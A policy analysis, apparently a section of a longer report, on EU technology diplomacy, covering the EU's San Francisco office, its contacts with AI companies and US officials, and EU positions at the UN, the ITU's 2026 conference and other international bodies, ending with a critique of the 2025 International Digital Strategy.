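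Colorado's legislators acknowledged Europe's influence more openly. In May 2024 the state passed a law on high-risk AI systems that resembles parts of the AI Act. The law grew out of a working group of legislators from several states. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024) reports that EU officials had given the group multiple presentations. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, described the attitude as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". It's hard to tell how much the office contributed, because legislators could also have read the AI Act themselves. In August 2025 Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

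Both supporters and opponents of the office had reasons to exaggerate its influence. De Graaf naturally wanted to show results. *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warned that AI companies would get "pinched" between Brussels and Sacramento. It pointed out that Wiener had welcomed the office to San Francisco and then sponsored SB 1047, but this does not establish that the office shaped the bill.

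### Dealing with AI companies

Generative AI had barely come up when de Graaf arrived, but within a year it was almost the only topic at technology events. Companies that had long complained about EU regulation began to ask him why the AI Act was taking so long. His team met Nvidia "quite regularly" to learn about the chip market, and consulted Stanford about what outsiders could find out about large language models. He also saw a problem for regulators in free models, which were spreading the technology far beyond the handful of powerful companies the EU had expected to deal with.

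The office held public sessions on AI in a series called Brussels to the Bay. The EEAS's *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024) lists one on AI governance around the world in April 2023 and one on the AI Act on 14 December 2023, days after negotiators had agreed on the law. In March 2024 the office held a separate information session on the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Another Brussels to the Bay session, in November 2024, covered international AI governance and safety. The subjects were timely, but the EEAS does not report anything that a company or official did differently afterwards.

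Much of the documented contact with AI laboratories came through visitors from Brussels. Flaherty's *EU opens Silicon Valley office to take on US tech* reports that Breton planned to meet the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia when he inaugurated the office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, arranged to see Anthropic's chief executive in May 2025. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy, scheduled a first meeting with OpenAI's Sam Altman in March 2026. The office helps with visits like these, though commissioners might well get such appointments without it.

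A harder test came in spring 2026, when the EU sought access to American AI models. On 11 May a Commission spokesman confirmed talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access, according to Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were due in San Francisco that day to ask about Anthropic's Mythos model and request access for the EU. Neither report mentions de Graaf's office. It may have helped in private, but the Commission evidently handled the negotiations itself, even in San Francisco.

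### Washington turns hostile

The EU had also wanted the office to support the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the EU and the United States set up in 2021. De Graaf had co-chaired two of its ten working groups. He credited the TTC with progress on AI and technical standards, and with quick coordination of export controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. He particularly valued the personal contacts, which meant knowing "who to call to avoid surprises". In 2022 he was exchanging Signal messages with Tim Wu, President Biden's competition adviser.

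Such contacts last only as long as the people involved stay in their jobs. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and does not appear to have met since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The San Francisco office's page still lists advancing the TTC's work as an aim.

De Graaf had also relied on the EU and the US wanting similar things. He called the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights a "carbon copy" of the AI Act, except that it was voluntary. It therefore bound neither companies nor the next president. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe should avoid rules that "strangle" AI. Meanwhile, Meta and Google were attacking the EU's draft code of practice for general AI models. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* suggested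 that the pressure might be working, as the Commission had just withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton, who had opened the office two and a half years earlier, from entering the United States, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

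In September 2022 de Graaf told MLex that the EU had "successfully managed to clarify" that its laws did not single out American giants. Cruz's letter arrived eleven months later, and by 2025 the complaint that they did was close to official American policy. An office of five people could hardly have prevented this, but correcting that belief was one of its main tasks, and in Washington it failed. Virkkunen was still trying to correct it in September 2026, when she played down the differences between the two sides' rules, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026).

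The office's 2026 programme shows how the EU adapted. It began in January with a session on how the Digital Markets Act can help innovation, with speakers from the review site Yelp and the technology blog Techdirt. The programme turned to cybersecurity in March. In April, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, visited and promoted simpler rules. According to the EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay* (2026), he presented a plan called EU Inc., which would let founders set up a company online within 48 hours, and promised AI developers more legal certainty under the EU's data protection law.

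McGrath also explained the Digital Fairness Act, a law against manipulative and addictive design that the Commission planned to propose by the end of the year. Swift (2026), in *European consumer protection chief brings digital regulation message to Silicon Valley*, reported his assurance that it would fill gaps rather than add another layer of regulation. McGrath also met California's privacy agency, maintaining the EU's ties with the state.

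In May the office hosted Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, for a discussion with about 100 members of Silicon Valley's European community, including founders and investors. According to the EEAS's *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* (2026), many said their main obstacles in Europe were raising money and the fragmented market. In 2022 de Graaf mostly told American companies what EU law required of them. By 2026 the office was also telling Europeans in California that the EU would make business easier, a message less likely to cause friction with the American government.

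### A pilot and a rival idea

De Graaf called the office a "pilot" and said the EU might open similar ones in other large economies with regional technology centres, such as India and China. It does not seem to have done so. The closest equivalent is a European Legal Gateway Office in India, which the European Commission launched as a pilot in February 2026. That office is part of the EU's work on skills and migration and is meant to help Indian technology workers come to Europe legally.

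Sven Koopmans, a Dutch diplomat who was the EU's envoy for the Middle East peace process under Borrell, wants governments to go much further. In *Het wordt tijd voor een diplomatieke post aan het Hof van Elon* ("It's time for a diplomatic post at the Court of Elon"), Koopmans (2026) asked in November of that year why countries send an ambassador to the pope but no permanent representative to the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He observed that the heads of technology companies have a direct line to the American president and growing influence over security and daily life, while diplomacy still concentrates on states. He considered Altman's appearance before the Security Council the most important contribution to the UN's opening week that September, less for what Altman said than because a company and its technology were at the top of the agenda.

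The comparison with the pope is weaker than it looks. The Holy See has a recognised place in international law and sends its own ambassadors, whereas a company could expel an envoy at any time. The EU also regulates these companies, and the AI Act entitles it to demand information that an envoy could only request. An envoy who depended on a company's goodwill might also become reluctant to report bad news about it.

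Still, the talks over Mythos support Koopmans's point, since the Commission had to negotiate with a private company for something it wanted, much as it would with a government. De Graaf's small team can't follow any single laboratory closely while also looking after start-ups, state legislators and visiting politicians. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the EU could try the idea cheaply by having one member of the office work only on following a laboratory. It would need someone else for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

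## How did the EU pursue technology rules in international bodies, and what changed after Borrell?

The San Francisco office dealt mostly with companies and American officials, but the rules-based internet Borrell argued for depended on agreements between governments. Most international bodies work by consensus or give each country one vote, so the EU has to persuade governments that have no particular reason to want European rules.

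In both the 2022 and 2023 conclusions of the Council of the EU, foreign ministers said that EU governments should first agree on one position and then look for allies. In 2022 they asked for "tailored approaches to build coalitions" in the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. In 2023 they wanted the EU to raise UN and other negotiations in its regular digital talks with partners such as Japan and South Korea, so that it would already have supporters when the bargaining began.

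They also wanted to coordinate on candidates for senior international posts. In 2022 they added that this had to respect "national competences", meaning each government can still put forward its own candidate.

As the last part of the method, ministers wanted to use Global Gateway to pair investment with European standards and help on digital rules, as in the digital economy packages. In the Council of the EU's 2023 conclusions, they also asked the European Investment Bank to consider lending more for mobile networks and undersea cables. A government that has built its network and written its laws with European help may well find European positions easier to support, though ministers didn't describe this as a way to win votes.

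### Who speaks for the EU?

The EU is not a state, so its status differs from one body to the next. Borrell's service played a large part in some negotiations and a very small one in others.

| Body | Who speaks for the European side | Role of the EEAS |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The EU Delegation in New York, when member states agree | Large, though only member states vote |
| International Telecommunication Union | National governments, with separate statements by the Commission | Helps with coordination |
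| G7 | France, Germany and Italy for themselves, and the presidents of the Commission and the European Council for the EU | Small on AI, which the Commission handles |
| UNESCO | Mainly national governments, with the EU as an observer | Helps with coordination |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | The Commission, with a mandate from member states | Small |

EU representation is most awkward at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, satellite orbits and telecom standards. At its development conference in Baku in November 2025, Poland's *Statement for the WTDC High Level Segment* (2025) began by listing the 26 EU countries Poland was speaking for, which were all the members except Hungary. The European Commission (2025) gave a separate statement.

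EU governments coordinate there on politically sensitive questions. CEPT, a wider European body that includes non-EU countries such as Azerbaijan, concentrates on technical questions and prepares common proposals. The Council of the European Union's *Strengthening cooperation between the European Union and the International Telecommunications Union* (2025), a note by the Polish presidency, reports that many EU members are not represented at the ITU's main conferences. This is a rather basic problem, because having 27 votes is one of the EU's main advantages in the ITU. Poland suggested that absent governments should at least vote by proxy.

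Telecoms officials, not Borrell's diplomats, have generally led the EU's work on technology rules in international bodies. The Council of the European Union's *EU lines to take for the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (2022) shows that ministers for agriculture and fisheries approved the EU's positions for that year's conference, on the same day that foreign ministers approved the first full conclusions on digital diplomacy. Any group of EU ministers can pass a text that national officials have already settled, so the ITU positions did not need a debate among foreign ministers.

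### The Global Digital Compact

In 2022 ministers wanted the EU to "significantly contribute" to the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation. In 2023 they named two priorities for the compact, human rights and the multi-stakeholder model, but set no separate aim for AI.

UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, two months before Borrell left office. Sweden and Zambia had led the negotiations, and because that role required finding a compromise, Sweden couldn't simply argue for the EU's position. In the compact, governments commit to protecting human rights online and refraining from internet shutdowns, and they reaffirm that the internet should have multi-stakeholder governance. This is close to what the EU wanted on both its priorities. However, the compact is not legally binding, so a government that shuts down its internet faces no penalty under it.

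On AI, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities, and a global dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern the technology. They also supported a risk-based approach and human oversight. These principles resemble the EU's, but unlike the AI Act, the compact doesn't sort AI systems by risk or prohibit any uses.

The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, with 40 experts on the panel, and planned the first full dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. In its June 2026 stocktaking, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission wrote that the EU had been engaging "openly and constructively" in the dialogue. It did not mention any particular proposal the EU had made there.

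### The review of internet governance

The UN held a World Summit on the Information Society in two stages, in 2003 and 2005. The second stage led to the Internet Governance Forum, whose mandate was due to expire in 2025. That year UN members held a twenty-year review of the summit's results, known as WSIS+20.

EU ministers had prepared for this in 2023. They wanted an "improved" forum to remain the main global platform for multi-stakeholder discussions, and support for an open and decentralised internet. In 2025 the Commission and Borrell's successor, Kaja Kallas, added that the EU would oppose "state-controlled Internet architectures".

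In December 2025, UN members agreed by consensus to make the forum permanent. They also linked follow-up to the summit more closely with the Global Digital Compact, which should reduce the risk of two sets of UN meetings on the same issues. The Commission and Kallas had raised this concern in their strategy that June.

This is the closest match between an aim the EU set under Borrell and a final result. The Commission credits the EU with a "leading role", which is plausible, but this is the Commission's own assessment, and the agreement needed the consent of governments far beyond Europe. Although permanent, the forum cannot make binding decisions, which may be one reason why governments that want more state control over the internet were willing to keep it.

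### The 2026 telecoms conference

The highest decision-making body of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is its Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to elect the agency's leaders and set its programme. In 2023 EU ministers said the EU should clarify its "strategic goals" for the 2026 conference. They wanted the ITU to commit to internet access for everyone, with respect for human rights. They also wanted closer European coordination on technical standards, including 6G.

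On 8 June 2026, ministers approved detailed positions for the Plenipotentiary Conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which opened in Doha five months later. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), they opposed both a new world conference on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecoms, and any "substantive revision" of the treaty. Governments had last tried to rewrite it in 2012, when they split over provisions on the internet. The EU feared that another attempt would bring the internet further under state control.

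Ministers also wanted the ITU to keep to its existing mandate and avoid duplicating other organisations' work. They wanted better protection for undersea cables and more help for countries facing satellite navigation interference, which endangers aircraft and ships. On AI, they cited the aims of the AI Act and supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on AI for development. They again added "within its mandate", which suggests they didn't want the ITU to become a global AI regulator.

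The conference ended on 27 November. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the ITU's 194 members attended and 158 signed the final texts. Governments agreed to cooperate more on the resilience of undersea, land and satellite networks, to make internet access more affordable, and to prioritize standards for the security and interoperability of AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) also reports consensus on space communications. The EU had asked for the work on cables and access, and the AI standards look compatible with its position, though it had put more emphasis on AI for development.

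The outcome on the treaty is less clear. Some governments had proposed reopening it, while others wanted to end its review altogether. There were also proposals on the ITU's role in internet identifiers and the security of the domain name system. CircleID notes that the ITU's closing announcement doesn't explain how governments resolved these disputes, and only authorised users can open the provisional final texts. The public therefore can't yet check whether the EU achieved its most important political aim at the conference.

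EU nationals won two of the ITU's five top posts in the 2026 elections. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, to become head of the development bureau, and that Eric Fournier of France will head the radio bureau. EU nationals had held one top post since the 2022 elections, when Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania became deputy secretary-general. Adel Darwish of Bahrain won that post this time, in a contest that needed a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026).

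Eight countries stood for the five seats reserved for Eastern Europe and northern Asia on the ITU's governing council, and EU countries also won four of these. Telecompaper's *Romania secures 9th term on ITU Council* lists the four as Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. Russia won no seat or post, which fits the EU's commitment to a common line against Russia in international bodies. China won seats on the council and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies.

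The Commission had reported "effective EU coordination" on candidates in June. This coordination may well have helped Leosk, but ITU members vote in secret, so we cannot tell whether EU governments voted together. Leosk also needed many votes from outside Europe.

Alexander sees the elections as a victory for democracies. She thinks the old dispute over who controls the internet is fading and that the American side has largely won. She managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, and regards that decision as the breakthrough. Her article appeared a week before the conference ended, and the proposals on the treaty and internet identifiers suggest that at least some governments still wanted to contest control of the internet. She is more convincing when she says that Europe and the Trump administration were still cooperating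 at the ITU while they argued over technology rules elsewhere.

### AI in the G7, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

In 2023 the ministers said they wanted G7 members to work on secure infrastructure, data flows and resilient supply chains. AI was not among these aims, although the G7 had started its Hiroshima process on AI the month before. That October, G7 leaders agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Under the code, companies should identify and reduce risks, and publish information about what their systems can and can't do. Some of this resembles the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary. The Commission did most of the EU's work on it, so Borrell's service deserves little of the credit.

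The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced a binding treaty on AI. The Commission negotiated the treaty for the EU and signed it on 5 September 2024, the first day it was open for signature. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and lets each government choose how to deal with risks from private companies. The treaty is compatible with the AI Act, as the EU wanted, but requires much less of companies.

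UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, before the Council adopted either set of full conclusions. In 2023, EU ministers named UNESCO only in a list of bodies where they wanted better coordination, so they set no specific goal for AI there that results could be measured against.

### The strategy under Kaja Kallas

Kallas and the Commission presented the International Digital Strategy on 5 June 2025. It is the main statement of digital foreign policy from her term so far, though EU leaders had asked for it while Borrell was in office.

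The EU's International Digital Strategy has three objectives: to make European technology more competitive through cooperation with partners, to promote security for the EU and its partners, and to shape global digital rules and standards. EEAS's *The European Union sets out its International Digital Strategy* promised a "rules-based global digital order", wording similar to Borrell's. But a statement from the launch, quoted in ICTbusiness' *The EU Sets Out Its International Digital Strategy*, also called digital technologies "central to defense" and cited AI on the battlefield in Ukraine.

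In the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission and Kallas called AI "fundamental for the future of humanity" and wrote that it should not become merely a contest for supremacy. Most of their proposals were about building and using AI. They wanted to attract investment to Europe, share AI models with partners for work on climate, health and farming, and help partner countries set up "AI Factories", centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. They also wanted to find uses for AI in the EU's foreign and defence policy. They promised to promote "good governance of AI globally", but did not say which rules they had in mind or what governments should do about dangerous systems.

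The main new instrument is the "Tech Business Offer", which packages European networks, software, AI and digital identity systems for partner countries. It builds on the idea behind Global Gateway but gives European companies a larger role.

Member states welcomed the strategy on 20 November 2025, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Advancing the International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025). They wanted the EU to choose partners according to its geopolitical, economic and security interests, and to lead on standards for secure and trustworthy AI. They also reaffirmed a human-centric approach "rooted in universal human rights". They asked Kallas to put the topic of critical and emerging technologies before foreign ministers by November 2026.

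In June 2026 the Commission told telecoms ministers that the strategy was "on track, with strong delivery". It cited new digital dialogues with Kenya and Morocco, a network linking seven supercomputing centres in Europe with seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, and more than 70 partnerships between businesses from the two regions. North Macedonia, Serbia and Moldova are to host "antennas" of the AI Factories. The EU is also supporting a Nigerian plan for 90,000 km of fibre-optic cable.

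This is more concrete than the investment promises of 2023, though many of the other entries are meetings, letters of intent and business events. A central project in the strategy was a Digital Partnership Network with "high-level representatives", but a year later the Commission was still working to establish it and expected the first discussions to be at a technical level.

### Did the EU move from values to security?

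Jovan Kurbalija, head of the diplomatic training organisation Diplo, thinks the strategy shifts the focus from values to security and economic competition. He compares it with the 2023 conclusions and finds that it still includes human rights but ranks them below other goals. He also thinks the EU has become less interested in spreading its laws abroad. A summary in Digital Watch's *Europe's new digital diplomacy* describes the shift more strongly, as a change "from principles to power".

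The order of the objectives supports him. Ministers began their 2023 priority actions with human rights, while the Commission and Kallas put competitiveness first. The Commission's 2026 stocktaking follows the same pattern, with pages on partnerships and business but only four paragraphs on global governance.

Some of Kurbalija's evidence is weaker. He is wrong to say that the strategy omits the internet shutdowns and online censorship that ministers opposed in 2023. The Commission and Kallas mention both as misuses of technology that internet governance has to deal with, though they propose no specific action against them. In the 2023 conclusions, ministers covered most of the material on vulnerable groups and digital literacy in a single numbered paragraph, not the "numerous paragraphs" he describes.

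Kurbalija points out that the 2025 strategy never mentions the AI Act. The 2023 conclusions don't name it either, but the omission means more in 2025 because by then the EU had a finished law to promote. The omission may reflect American hostility to European regulation, as he suggests, or growing doubts within Europe. But a year later ministers cited the AI Act by name in their positions for the ITU conference, so the EU had not stopped using it in diplomacy.

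The EU also kept trying to export its rules more generally. In the section on online platforms, the Commission and Kallas promised to keep promoting the EU's "regulatory approach" to other governments and in international bodies. They also wanted partner countries to recognise the EU's rules on the cybersecurity of products, and they were promoting European standards for electronic invoices and digital identity. These rules and standards are useful to companies and will probably provoke Washington less than rules on AI or social media.

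Kurbalija exaggerates most when he writes that the strategy links advanced digital technology to defence "for the first time". In their 2022 conclusions, ministers had already listed support for the EU's security and defence policy among the purposes of digital diplomacy. They also observed that digital technologies can "shift the geopolitical balance of power" and called for greater "technological and digital sovereignty". The strategy does go further, with plans to promote Europe's defence technology industry and to work with Ukraine on military innovation.

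The two texts also have different authors, as Kurbalija acknowledges. Member states negotiated the 2023 conclusions, while the Commission and the High Representative wrote the strategy. The November 2025 conclusions are a fairer comparison because they also come from the member states. Governments kept the commitment to human rights almost unchanged in the 2025 text but wrote much more about defence, European companies and economic interests.

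Kurbalija is therefore right about the change in priorities, but it was more gradual than he suggests. Borrell had already argued in 2023 that Europe needed to lead in technology to set rules. Under Kallas, the EU put technology leadership ahead of setting rules.
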